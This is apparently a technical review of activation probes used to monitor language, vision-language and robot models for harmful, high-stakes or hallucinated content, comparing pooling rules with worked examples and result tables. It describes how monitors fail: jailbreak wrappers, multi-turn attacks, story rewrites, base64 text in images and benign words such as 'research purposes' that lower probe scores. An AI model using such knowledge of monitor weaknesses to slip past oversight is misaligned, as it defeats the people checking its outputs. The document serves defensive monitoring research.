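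The benefit also depended on which model wrote the text. When Qwen3 processed text by OLMo 3, a weaker model, averaging more tokens first improved the match and then made it worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that OLMo 3's factual errors, such as placing a Dublin power station in Ontario, conflicted with what Qwen3 had learned. A monitor that uses one model's activations to check another's responses could have the same problem.

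These results are indirect evidence about probes, because the alignment score compares all the similarities between examples at once, while a probe needs to detect only one property. The experiment supports averaging over a response to capture its general subject. It gives no reason to expect the same gain from averaging over a user's prompt or when detecting a single harmful sentence.

### Averaging a whole multimodal prompt

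Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built a detector of harmful prompts that does average the prompt. For images it uses Molmo-7B, a VLM, and for speech LLaMA-Omni 8B. It works as follows:

1. **Pool.** At a given layer, average the activations of all the prompt's tokens. With an image, the result depends on the image tokens' share of the prompt.
2. **Choose a layer.** Compute the average cosine similarity between images and their own captions, and subtract the average similarity between images and other images' captions. A high value means that the layer represents an image and a description of it in similar ways. For speech, transcripts take the place of captions. The score peaked at layer 22 of 28 in Molmo and layer 21 of 32 in LLaMA-Omni.
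3. **Classify.** Train a small neural network, with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, to label the average as harmful or harmless.

The second step requires pooling because an image and its caption have different numbers of tokens, and cosine similarity takes a single vector for each.

The detector reached an average accuracy of 88.31% on 11 image tests and 93.09% on nine speech tests. It scored at least 89% on ten of the image tests but only 0.4% on the other, which shows harmful requests as images of base64-encoded text. Verma and colleagues note that the detector may fail when the underlying model does not understand the input.

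These figures show that a classifier on averaged activations can recognise many kinds of attack, but not that averaging is the best choice. Verma and colleagues compared layers in the text version of their detector but never tested another pooling rule, so using the last token might have worked as well or better.

The image result has a more serious weakness. The harmful training examples came from two datasets of attacks, JailBreakV-28K and VLSafe, and the harmless ones came from MM-Vet v2, a test of general ability. The classifier could have learned to distinguish the datasets by their style of image or question. The training data also had 3,024 harmful examples and only 517 harmless ones, so labeling everything harmful would have been 85% accurate on it.

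The tests would not have exposed this. As Verma and colleagues describe them, the image tests contain only attacks, so accuracy is the share of attacks flagged, and a detector that flagged every prompt would score 100%. They report no false positive rate for images, and they used the harmless images both to choose the layer and to train the classifier.

The speech result is more convincing. Verma and colleagues took equal numbers of harmful and harmless training examples from one text dataset and converted them to speech. One of the speech tests is based on online comments from a dataset that also contains harmless text. Accuracy on that test was 82.03%, the lowest of the nine.

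### Robots that fail on averaged activations

The main counterexample comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tests whether these models still work when averages replace the activations of individual tokens. Its main example, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, combines a VLM called PaliGemma with an "action expert", a second network whose 50 action tokens correspond to the robot's next 50 movements.

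Grant and colleagues replaced the activations of one layer with reconstructions from sparse autoencoders while a simulated robot worked, and counted how often the robot completed its task. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that encodes an activation with few active features (here 64) and then reconstructs the activation from that code. One version encoded each token separately, while the other encoded the average over tokens and copied its reconstruction to every position.

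On pick-and-place tasks, the unmodified model succeeded 93.8% of the time. Altering the action expert reduced average success to 83.6% with per-token codes and 8.9% with mean-pooled codes, so about 10 points of the larger drop came from reconstruction itself and the other 75 from averaging. In PaliGemma, averaging in the first 14 layers stopped the robot almost completely, but with averaging in the last four layers it still succeeded 60–85% of the time, compared with 87.5% without any change.

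Other models varied just as widely. These are the success rates averaged over layers and sets of tasks:

| Model | Untouched | Per-token codes | Mean-pooled codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (action expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile with a smaller test in the same paper, where mean-pooled codes cut success to 2.0% in GR00T and 3.3% in X-VLA. Success rose to 82.0% and 100% when Grant and colleagues kept the original activations and added only the autoencoder's edit. That method preserves the differences between positions, so the higher success rates do not show that the average was enough.

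Splitting each activation into two parts, xₜ = m + dₜ, helps explain the failures. Here m is the average over the span and dₜ is token t's difference from that average. Averaging keeps m and discards every dₜ. In the action expert, dₜ apparently includes the stage of the movement, such as approaching an object or letting go of it. With the same vector at all 50 positions, the model loses the information that distinguishes these stages. Grant and colleagues suggest that activations in PaliGemma's late layers represent the scene and the goal in much the same way at every position, so averaging loses little.

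Models can differ in whether they encode the same kind of information similarly across token positions. Grant and colleagues replaced a robot's instruction with filler words and tried to restore the goal by editing activations at those positions. In π0.5, adding the same direction at every position restored the goal in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 12 of 150 without the edit. In SmolVLA, a single direction never worked in 150 attempts, but a different edit at each position worked in 26 of 50.

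Monitoring a robot is easier than controlling it, because a controller needs nearly all the information in the activations, whereas a classifier needs only one property, which may lie entirely in the average, m. A probe on m could identify the robot's task even if the robot could not perform the task from m alone. Averaging makes a linear probe fail only if m contains no information about the property, for example if the token scores are +1 and −1 in one class and −1 and +1 in the other, so that both average to zero.

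A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the robot will work either. The mean-pooled autoencoders reproduced more than 95% of the variance in their target, the average over tokens, yet the robot failed. The score measures only how well they reproduced that average. A probe can also read a property that doesn't influence behaviour. In all five models, linear probes on late layers identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, although the robots' behaviour often depended little on the instruction.

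## The case for learned attention weights

Mean pooling gives a comma the same weight as the word "launder", and a last-token readout uses only the last token. An attention probe learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each token. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, traces the idea to a 2025 paper on sparse autoencoders by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, in which attention probes are a minor part.

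### Two vectors and a softmax

The attention-pooling formula uses two learned vectors. The query vector q determines how much each token counts, and w determines each token's score. In an attention probe, researchers usually call w the value vector and write it v. Each token has a relevance rₜ = q · xₜ and a score sₜ = v · xₜ. The softmax function turns the relevances into weights aₜ = exp(rₜ) / Σᵤ exp(rᵤ), and the probe outputs Σₜ aₜsₜ + b.

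Take three tokens with activations of two numbers each, and let q = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and b = 0:

| Token | Activation | Relevance r | exp(r) | Weight | Token score s | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −1 | −0.09 |
| 2 | (2, 3) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 3 | 2.00 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.00 |
| **Sum** | | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | **1.91** |

With the same token scores, the mean would be 0.67, the last token would give 0 and the maximum would give 3.

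A probe can have several heads, each with its own query and value vectors, and add up their outputs:

score = Σₕ Σₜ aₕₜ (vₕ · xₜ) + b

Within one head, giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others, but two heads can each give most of their weight to a different kind of token without this tradeoff.

Setting q = 0 makes all the weights equal, which gives mean pooling. EleutherAI starts training from this point by setting every query vector to zero. Multiplying q by ten in the example gives token 2 a weight of 0.99995, so the probe in effect selects the token with the highest relevance, which is not necessarily the one with the highest score.

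Selecting the last token is harder, because q can give it a high relevance only if something in its activation marks it as the last. EleutherAI therefore adds a learned multiple of each token's position to its relevance. As that multiple grows, all the weight moves to the end of the text. A probe with this addition can imitate either a mean probe or a last-token probe, so with ideal training it would fit its training data at least as well as either, but that does not guarantee better results on new data.

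The softmax probe is a close relative that uses one vector for both jobs:

aₜ = exp(w · xₜ / φ) / Σᵤ exp(w · xᵤ / φ)

The output is again the weighted sum of the token scores w · xₜ. The temperature φ is set in advance. A very high temperature gives the mean and a very low one gives the maximum. With the token scores above and φ = 5, the weights are 0.22, 0.50 and 0.27, and the output is 1.28.

Softmax and attention probes differ most on tokens that suggest a request is harmless. A softmax probe always gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, whereas an attention probe can give the most weight to a token that lowers the overall score. McKenzie and colleagues show an example in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* in which "jammer" has a high token score but "research" and "purposes" have the largest weights, so the probe classifies the text as low-stakes.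 This helps if the context is harmless, but a user with bad intentions could add the same words. The team also found that ethical language could mislead their attention probe, as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering".

### Updating the score during generation

An attention probe can score a response as the model writes it, without rereading earlier tokens. For each head, it keeps two running sums, the numerator N = Σ exp(rₜ)sₜ and the denominator Z = Σ exp(rₜ). When a new token arrives, the probe adds one term to each sum and divides N by Z. In the example, after two tokens N is 21.17 and Z is 8.39, so the output is 2.52. The third token adds 0 to N and 2.72 to Z, and the output falls to 1.91.

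Kramár and colleagues derive an equivalent rule that stores the current average A instead of the numerator:

A_new = A + β(s − A), where β = exp(r) / Z_new

Here r and s belong to the new token, and β is its share of the total weight. They store the logarithm of Z because the exponentials can grow too large for a computer to represent. The amount of computation grows only linearly with the length of the text, since q is the same for every token. In the language model's own attention layers, each new token has its own query, which the model must compare with all the earlier tokens. The shortcut would not work for a probe that stacked several attention layers.

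Learned attention weights add negligible compute over mean pooling. For Llama-3.3-70B, McKenzie and colleagues estimate about 16,000 operations per token for an attention probe and 8,000 for a mean probe. Running the same model a second time as a monitor would take about 140 billion operations per token.

### Six pooling rules on high-stakes requests

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a text-only model, to recognise high-stakes interactions: those in which the model's output or actions could have serious real-world consequences. The category includes ordinary requests for medical or investment advice, so it is broader than harmful requests. They compared six rules:

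- the mean
- the last token
- the maximum
- the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens
- the softmax probe, with φ = 5
- an attention probe with one head

GPT-4o wrote the training examples in four languages and various tones, with lengths from about 20 to 200 words. It also rated how high the stakes were in each, and the team dropped examples with middling ratings or low confidence. They then removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could identify from words such as "trivial".

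The test sets came from other sources, and five of the six contain text written by people. The six sets cover conversations with an AI assistant (2,984 test examples), use of software tools (734), medical transcriptions (604), conversations between doctors and patients (86), mental health (540), and attempts to provoke harmful answers (1,513). GPT-4o also labeled these examples, and half of each set was labeled high-stakes. The probes may therefore have learned to predict GPT-4o's labels rather than actual stakes, although people who checked the labels by hand largely agreed with them.

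The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, with only small gaps between them. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, at more than 0.95, while softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. The last-token probe did poorly throughout. The two maximum-based rules came close to the best probes only on the doctor-patient conversations, the smallest test set.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the three best rules did well because they use every token, and judging the stakes often requires the whole context. But the last token can also draw on the whole context, so its poor result means the model had not gathered the relevant information there in a form the probe could use. The last token might have done better at another layer, since the team chose layer 31 of 80 using an early probe design and kept it for all six rules.

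The results give little reason to prefer learned weights to a plain average for this task, and the average performed best when training sets were small. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. The team therefore recommends probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a larger model.

### More heads and fairer baselines

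EleutherAI tested probes with one, two and eight attention heads on two small text-only models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. On a group of datasets that included jailbreaks, banking queries, news and code, mean-pooled probes generally beat last-token probes. Probes with one attention head had mixed results against mean-pooled probes, but probes with eight heads mostly beat them. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight.

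A second group of datasets came from *Neurons In A Haystack*, an earlier study of what individual neurons represent. On these, using the last token generally worked better than taking the mean. Even an attention probe with one head beat the mean, but one with eight heads was not clearly better than the last token, although it could in principle have learned to attend only to that token. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes mostly match whichever simple rule suits the dataset. That is still useful to a developer who does not know the best rule in advance.

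The choice of optimiser can distort comparisons between attention probes and mean probes. EleutherAI trained its attention probes with AdamW, but its mean probes did better with LBFGS, an optimiser that suits small problems. Attention probes with eight heads always beat mean probes trained with AdamW, and usually beat those trained with LBFGS.

Kramár and colleagues saw a larger effect on public datasets covering ethics, truthfulness and news. Their attention probe beat logistic regression results from earlier work by about 0.03 in median AUROC. Their own linear probe reached 0.81, roughly 0.13 below the same logistic regression, which they attribute to training settings tuned for larger probes. If they had compared attention only with that linear probe, its benefit would have looked about five times as large.

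Their main experiment, on requests for help with cyberattacks, shows a much bigger advantage for attention:

| Test prompts | Error | Linear probe with mean pooling | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Missed | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | Missed | 70.5% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 47.6% | 43.4% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Missed | 63.3% | 35.9% |
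| Harmless coding requests | Flagged | 1.05% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% |

The attention probe did better in every row of the table, though it missed most attacks in very long prompts. The gap on known jailbreaks could reflect dilution, since a jailbreak often surrounds a request with other text. But the attention probe also passes each activation through a small neural network, which the linear probe lacks, and the training settings may again have hurt the linear probe. The table therefore supports the attention probe's whole design over a linear mean probe, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the learned weights.

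### Attention over image patches

Research on image encoders separates these effects better. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares ways of reading frozen encoders, mainly on ImageNet, a task of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Its method, efficient probing, learns several queries. Each query has its own weights over the patches and uses them to average a different part of the patches' features. A linear classifier then takes the concatenated averages as input.

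The gain over an ordinary linear probe depended on how the encoder had been trained:

| Encoder | Training task | Linear probe | Efficient probing | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL | Generate images | 32.7% | 57.0% | 24.3 |
| MAE ViT-B | Reconstruct hidden patches | 67.7% | 75.6% | 7.9 |
| SigLIP ViT-L | Match images with text | 84.1% | 86.1% | 2.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L | Match images with text | 82.3% | 83.4% | 1.1 |
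| DINO ViT-B | Give matching summaries of different views of an image | 77.3% | 77.8% | 0.5 |

The linear probe reads the encoder's summary token or, for DiT and SigLIP, the average of the patches. Learned attention weights helped most for encoders that were not trained to summarize the whole image, which left useful information spread over the patches. The gains were small for encoders from the CLIP and SigLIP families, which many VLMs use.

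For MAE, the researchers also varied the parts of the probe. A plain average of the patches reached 66.7%, and adding a learned projection of the features raised this to 68.0%. A single query without a projection reached 71.7%, so the learned weights alone added 5 points with only 768 extra parameters. Twelve queries reached 72.1% without the projection and 75.1% with it, so the extra queries helped little unless the probe could also transform the features.

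Medical imaging provides a weaker test. Wald, Hamamci and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding*, trained encoders on chest CT scans divided into as many as 14,000 patches. They varied the pooling rule used while training the encoder and then measured how well probes detected abnormalities. The AUROC was 0.836 with max pooling, 0.831 with multi-head attention, 0.830 with average pooling and 0.828 with single-head attention.

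These differences are small, and they come from changing the pooling rule used to train the encoder, not the one used to probe it. Wald and colleagues discarded the encoder's pooling before probing, then trained new probes with five pooling rules and four learning rates and kept whichever did best on validation data. The encoder's features were about equally useful whichever rule it had trained with. The search is a sensible precaution, and the team thinks it helps explain why most of the older encoders they tested scored above 0.80, compared with about 0.75 in earlier reports.

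Both studies probe image encoders. The gains may not carry over to a VLM's decoder, where image tokens share the sequence with text and serve a different purpose.

### Overfitting, random seeds and explanations

Mean pooling's advantage on small training sets suggests that an attention probe's extra parameters can cause overfitting. The number of parameters is not decisive, though. On ImageNet, a compressed version of efficient probing with about 200,000 parameters reached 70.3%, beating a linear probe with almost four times as many. But ImageNet has over a million training images, while a developer may have only a few hundred examples of a rare harm.

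The evidence from monitors is more relevant. Kramár and colleagues trained on 3,175 prompts and saw at most mild overfitting on their validation data. Synthetic examples can also make up for a shortage of real ones. McKenzie and colleagues trained attention and softmax probes on synthetic data, then on real examples from the test domains. As few as 32 of these real examples improved the results significantly, and starting from synthetic data still helped when 256 were available.

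Random seeds are another concern. Fitting a linear probe to averages is a convex problem, which means that there are no inferior solutions in which training can get stuck. An attention probe has no such guarantee, so two runs on the same data can end with different weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and measured a weighted error over all their test sets:

| Probe | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on the test data |
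|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |

The best attention probe had about half the error of the typical one, but selecting on the validation data did not find it. Even the typical attention probe beat the best linear one. On the public datasets, the seed mattered less for attention, where the best seed beat the median by 0.007 AUROC, than for the linear probe, where it did so by 0.014. Trying many seeds takes little compute once the activations are stored, but the benefit depends on validation data that resemble the inputs the monitor will receive in use.

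Finally, a map of the weights does not explain the probe's decision, although it can look as if it does. A weight shows how much a token's score counts, but not whether the score is high or low. In the three-token example, token 3 has almost a quarter of the weight but contributes nothing. Multiplying each weight by its token score gives the exact contribution of each position. Even then, the probe may be responding to an earlier word, because the activation at "purposes" also contains information from the words before it.

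Using more heads makes the weights harder to interpret. EleutherAI found that single-head weights were sometimes informative. On a set of biographies, for instance, the probe gave most weight to words related to gender. With more heads, the weights generally spread over more tokens.

Some evidence suggests that the weights affect the result. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* replaced the weights of one head or query at a time with equal weights. Accuracy fell most when that head or query had concentrated on the object in the photograph. This supports reading the weights as a guide to what a head does across many images, but it does not explain any single decision.

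A developer can examine a single decision by changing the input and running the probe again. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes. When they deleted the word "emergency", the probe classified the question as low-stakes.

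## The case for scoring every token and flagging peaks or windows

An attention probe still reduces the whole span to a weighted average. Per-token scoring keeps a separate score for each token and flags the text if one token or a short passage scores high enough. This suits harms that occupy few tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token response contains 20 tokens of dangerous instructions that score 5 each, and the rest score −1. The mean is −0.88, barely above the −1 of a harmless response, but the highest score is 5.

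Per-token scores also let a monitor stop a response partway through. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that updates separate scores for unsafe content and hallucination at every token the model writes. To measure how early a monitor reacts, *TRACE* (2026) divides the position of the first token above the threshold by the length of the response. Because this measure covers only the responses that a monitor detects, a monitor that catches only obvious cases can look faster than one that also catches difficult cases later in the response.

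Per-token scores also show a reviewer where the signal arose. A score that jumps at the name of one chemical needs a different review from a score that stays high for a paragraph. As with attention weights, the peak may come after the word that caused it.

### Five rules on one series of scores

Let sₜ be the score of token t. The table compares five rules with the mean on two eight-token texts. One text has a single spike, and the other has a run of three fairly high scores.

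| Rule | Formula | Spike: 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Run: 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Σₜ sₜ / n | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| Maximum | maxₜ sₜ | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| MultiMax | Σₕ maxₜ sₕₜ | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Maximum of a moving average | maxₜ Eₜ, where Eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| Windowed maximum | maxₜ (sₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + sₜ) / k | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| Windowed attention probe | maxₜ (Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ), with j running over the k tokens up to t | 1.33 or 3.15 | 3.00 |

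Here α is 0.5 and each window has k = 3 tokens. With a threshold of 2.5, every rule except the mean flags the run. The maximum also flags the spike, while the moving average and the windowed maximum do not.

Kramár and colleagues introduced MultiMax, which takes a separate maximum for each learned head h and adds the maxima. In the table, a second head scores 0 everywhere, so the result equals the plain maximum. But heads can peak on different tokens. One might respond to the name of a target and another to a request for working code, so a prompt with both would score higher than a prompt with only one.

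Kramár and colleagues also combined the windowed maximum with attention pooling, using windows of 10 tokens. Within each window, the probe weights tokens by aⱼ = exp(rⱼ), where rⱼ is the token's relevance. In a three-token window containing the spike, equal relevances give a score of 1.33, the same as the windowed maximum. If the spike has a relevance of 2 and its neighbours 0, the spike gets 79% of the weight and the window scores 3.15. Whether this probe flags a lone spike therefore depends on how much relevance it has learned to give that token.

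Large spikes can still get past the smoothing rules. A spike would exceed the threshold of 2.5 if it were above 5 with α = 0.5, or above 7.5 with a window of three tokens. A wider window blocks more spikes but misses more short runs. At a width of eight, the run in the table would score 1.13, the same as the mean. The width should therefore match the shortest passage that the monitor needs to catch.

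### What peak rules catch and what they flag by mistake

Kramár and colleagues' cyberattack tests show how much the pooling rule matters. The table adds peak rules to the last section's comparison of mean pooling and attention. It leaves out very long prompts, where false alarms became a bigger problem for several peak rules.

| Training rule | Rule in use | Missed: attacks over several turns | Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | Flagged: harmless conversations about security |
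|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 63.3% | 47.6% | 8.2% |
| Mean | Maximum of a moving average | 5.4% | 14.2% | 75.4% |
| Attention | Attention | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.3% |
| Attention | MultiMax | 2.7% | 3.9% | 70.5% |
| MultiMax | MultiMax | 30.5% | 44.8% | 3.3% |
| Windowed attention | Windowed attention | 26.3% | 42.5% | 11.5% |

When a probe switched to a peak rule only after training, it caught nearly all the multi-turn attacks but also flagged most of the harmless conversations. One likely reason is that Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on short prompts, and a multi-turn conversation has more tokens, so there are more chances for one to score high. Training with MultiMax cut the false alarm rate from 70.5% to 3.3%, presumably because the probe learned to keep even the highest score in a harmless text low. But it missed about as many attacks as the ordinary attention probe.

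The harmless conversations were deliberately difficult. They build up over several turns, as some attacks do, but never become malicious. There were also few of them, judging by the percentages in the last column, which are all multiples of 1/61.

The windowed attention probe had a significantly lower overall error than the ordinary attention probe, but that measure includes the very long prompts. On the tests above, the windowed probe missed fewer multi-turn attacks but flagged more harmless conversations.

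### Training on labels for whole exchanges

Flagging peaks requires good scores for individual tokens, but developers usually have only one label for each exchange (a prompt and its response). Suppose two exchanges begin with the same paragraph about laboratory safety, then one explains how to make a poison and the other stays harmless. If a developer copies each exchange's label to all its tokens, the paragraph's activations are labelled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. The probe learns to give the paragraph a 50% probability of harm, although it contains nothing harmful.

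Labels for smaller pieces of text reduce the problem. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe trained on labels for chunks of a conversation. The probe scores every token with a small recurrent network that carries forward a summary of earlier tokens. It can learn which information to keep in that summary, whereas a moving average discounts earlier tokens at a fixed rate.

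Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, instead keep labels for whole exchanges and change the training loss. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and their monitor looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their linear probe reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 at once. Training has two steps:

1. **Smooth the scores.** Replace each token's score with the average over the last 16 tokens: z̄ₜ = (sₜ₋₁₅ + … + sₜ) / 16.
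2. **Weight the losses.** At each position, compute the loss Lₜ, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the exchange's label. Then add up the losses with weights that favour high scores: loss = Σₜ wₜLₜ, where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(z̄ᵤ/τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. Suppose an exchange has smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions. The weights are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, which gives these losses:

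| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

The probe can give low scores to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange with almost no increase in loss, but a single high score in a harmless exchange accounts for nearly the whole loss. This matches how the monitor is used, since a single flag is enough to block the rest of the response.

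The softmax probe from the last section uses similar weights, but it applies them to the scores and computes one loss for the whole text. Here the weights apply to the losses, so the probe learns to make a prediction at every position. When the probe is running, Cunningham and colleagues replace the 16-token window with a moving average, which requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores.

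### Testing the smoothing and the weighted loss

Cunningham and colleagues tested variants of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get help with such weapons. They set each threshold so that the monitor would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, then measured how many attacks succeeded.

- The probe without smoothing or weighting let the most attacks through. Either change helped, and using both worked best.
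- A window of about 16 tokens gave the best results. Much shorter and much longer windows did worse.
- Training on the highest score so far also did worse, even when the team introduced the maximum gradually. They suggest that a maximum is hard to train because only the highest-scoring position affects the update.
- Reading fewer layers did worse. With all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

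The full probe blocked nearly as many attacks as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Anthropic later combined this kind of probe with a larger classifier to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These tests support both training changes but do not compare the probe with mean or attention pooling. They also count an attack as blocked if the monitor flags it at any point, even when most of the harmful answer has already appeared. The best window size may differ for other data, since other harms can take up fewer than 16 tokens.

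### Averaging the highest windows

A biologist and an attacker may use the same technical terms, so a probe that reacts to a few words will flag harmless research. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, keep the 16-token windows but replace the weighted loss. They average the eight highest window scores and compute one loss from that average. To discourage isolated peaks in harmless exchanges, they add a penalty on the variance of the window scores, weighted toward high-scoring windows. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well made detection worse in most tests, perhaps because evidence of harm can appear in separate places.

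The table shows results on two biological test sets for three text-only models. The measure, given in percent, is a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale so that very low rates count for more.

| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed attention probe | 56.5 | 55.2 | 73.2 |
| Anthropic's smoothing and weighted loss | 65.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
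| Eight highest windows | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 |
| Eight highest windows with variance penalty | 82.2 | 80.5 | 84.6 |

He and colleagues report a 35.55% relative increase in the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false positive rate. Most of the gain comes from averaging the highest windows rather than from the penalty. The ordinary AUROC changed much less, from 97.4% to 98.2% on Llama.

The comparison with Anthropic's method is probably fair, since Cunningham and Wei also co-wrote this paper. But the gain depends heavily on the test set. On Qwen3, the full method scored 94.1 against 86.7 on known attacks, and 66.9 against about 35 on an in-house set of biology conversations. On chemical weapons, the lead was only 1.7 to 2.8 points, and on Llama that was about as large as the variation between runs.

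On the high-stakes requests collected by McKenzie et al., the method lost to ordinary attention pooling by 2.4 to 4.4 points, averaged over the six test sets, although He et al. write in their paper's text that the largest gap to the best alternative was 1.4. They attribute the loss to the loose definition of "high-stakes" and to the shorter texts, which average about 300 tokens compared with 3,000 for the weapons data. Another possible explanation, which McKenzie et al. gave for their own results, is that the stakes depend on the whole context, in which case there may be no peak to find.

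The method also does less to stop a single word from causing a harmful verdict than its description suggests. He and colleagues say that several windows must support a harmful verdict, but neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one extreme token can raise all eight top-scoring windows. For a lone spike, their average is the same as the highest window's score. The benefit may come from training, where the loss acts on eight windows at once.

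A further test used 448 harmless prompts that contain alarming biological terms, for example in crossword clues or requests to fix a typo. All the probes did worse on these prompts. The new method still beat Anthropic's by 1.5 points of AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3, but it failed on questions about a computer game in which the player spreads a disease.

### Using a last-token direction on every token

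A probe's direction also has to suit the positions where it will be used. When *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* applied last-token directions to every token of an answer or review, the maximum did significantly worse than the last token in every case:

| Concept | Rule in use | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Last token | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.969 |
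| Truthfulness | Maximum | 0.906 | 0.865 | 0.868 |
| Sentiment | Last token | 0.983 | 0.968 | 0.982 |
| Sentiment | Maximum | 0.940 | 0.890 | 0.928 |

The method computes a direction from the average activation of each class and the spread around it, both of which can differ in the middle of a text. A word there may score high for reasons unrelated to truth or sentiment, and taking the maximum over tokens keeps those high scores.

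The experiment did not test directions trained on all tokens, so its results don't count against them. It did test directions fitted to averaged activations, and taking the maximum score over tokens with these never beat using the last token either. But Anthropic's loss trains a probe to keep the scores of individual tokens low in texts without the concept, and fitting to averages does not.

### Tracking scores through a chain of reasoning

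*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* comes closer to a fair comparison because its probes pool the same way in training and in use. The probes had to predict whether a reasoning model's final response would be harmful, using the prompt and the chain of thought the model writes before it answers. Across seven models and four kinds of training data, the average AUROC was 0.925 with max pooling, 0.913 with average pooling and 0.720 with the last token. The last token did worst in all 28 combinations.

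The unstable last-token readings mentioned earlier changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a monitor with a fixed threshold would repeatedly switch its alarm on and off. Unlike the rules above, the max pooling here keeps the highest value so far of each entry in a transformed activation, then scores the result. The score can fall as well as rise because an entry can count for or against harm.

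Part of the last token's poor result may come from the training data. Some of the training texts ended with a fixed phrase, such as "The above content is", which the models' reasoning would not normally contain. Training the probes on the models' own reasoning halved the gap between the last token and max pooling, but the last token still averaged 0.855, compared with 0.960 for max pooling.

The researchers then described each full series of outputs by features such as its final value, its largest fall from a peak and its longest stretch above 0.7, and trained a second classifier on these features. In the 34 of 112 tests on harmful responses where the original probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the second classifier raised it by 0.217 on average. But the second classifier had an advantage because it learned from labels of what the models actually did, while most of the probes learned from labels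 that came with existing datasets.

For harmful responses, the most useful features described the final level of the series of probe scores. Before safe responses, the probe's score usually fell as the model moved from reading the prompt to reasoning about it. Taking the maximum over both parts would keep the high score from the prompt and could flag a model that was about to refuse.

### Locating hallucinated words in a VLM's answer

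The comparisons above all use text. *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions* (Schwartz, 2026) scores every token in a VLM's answer to find the words that the image does not support. The organisers of the SHROOM-Visions competition supplied answers from five VLMs in English, French, Italian and Chinese. Human annotators had marked the hallucinated passages, so the detector could train on labels for individual tokens.

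The detector gives the image, the prompt and the finished answer to a second model, a version of Qwen3.5-VL with 4 billion parameters. For each token of the answer, it joins two of this model's activations end to end:

feature of token t = [xₜ ; xₜ₋₁]

A small neural network then decides whether the token is part of a hallucination and, if so, which of five types, such as invented objects, misread text or wrong counts. The competition scored systems by the rank correlation, character by character, between their predicted probabilities and the annotators' marks. On Schwartz's validation data, a system that marked nothing would have scored about 0.287, because systems get credit for correctly leaving an answer unmarked.

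Schwartz first kept the model frozen and varied the layer for the current token. The score rose from 0.333 at the input to 0.372 at layer 16 of 32, and later layers did about equally well. A token's input vector contains no information about the image, but the previous token's activation still came from a fixed layer, apparently the last, where the model predicts the next word. Together, the two vectors could show whether the model had predicted the word that appeared, which may explain the score of 0.333.

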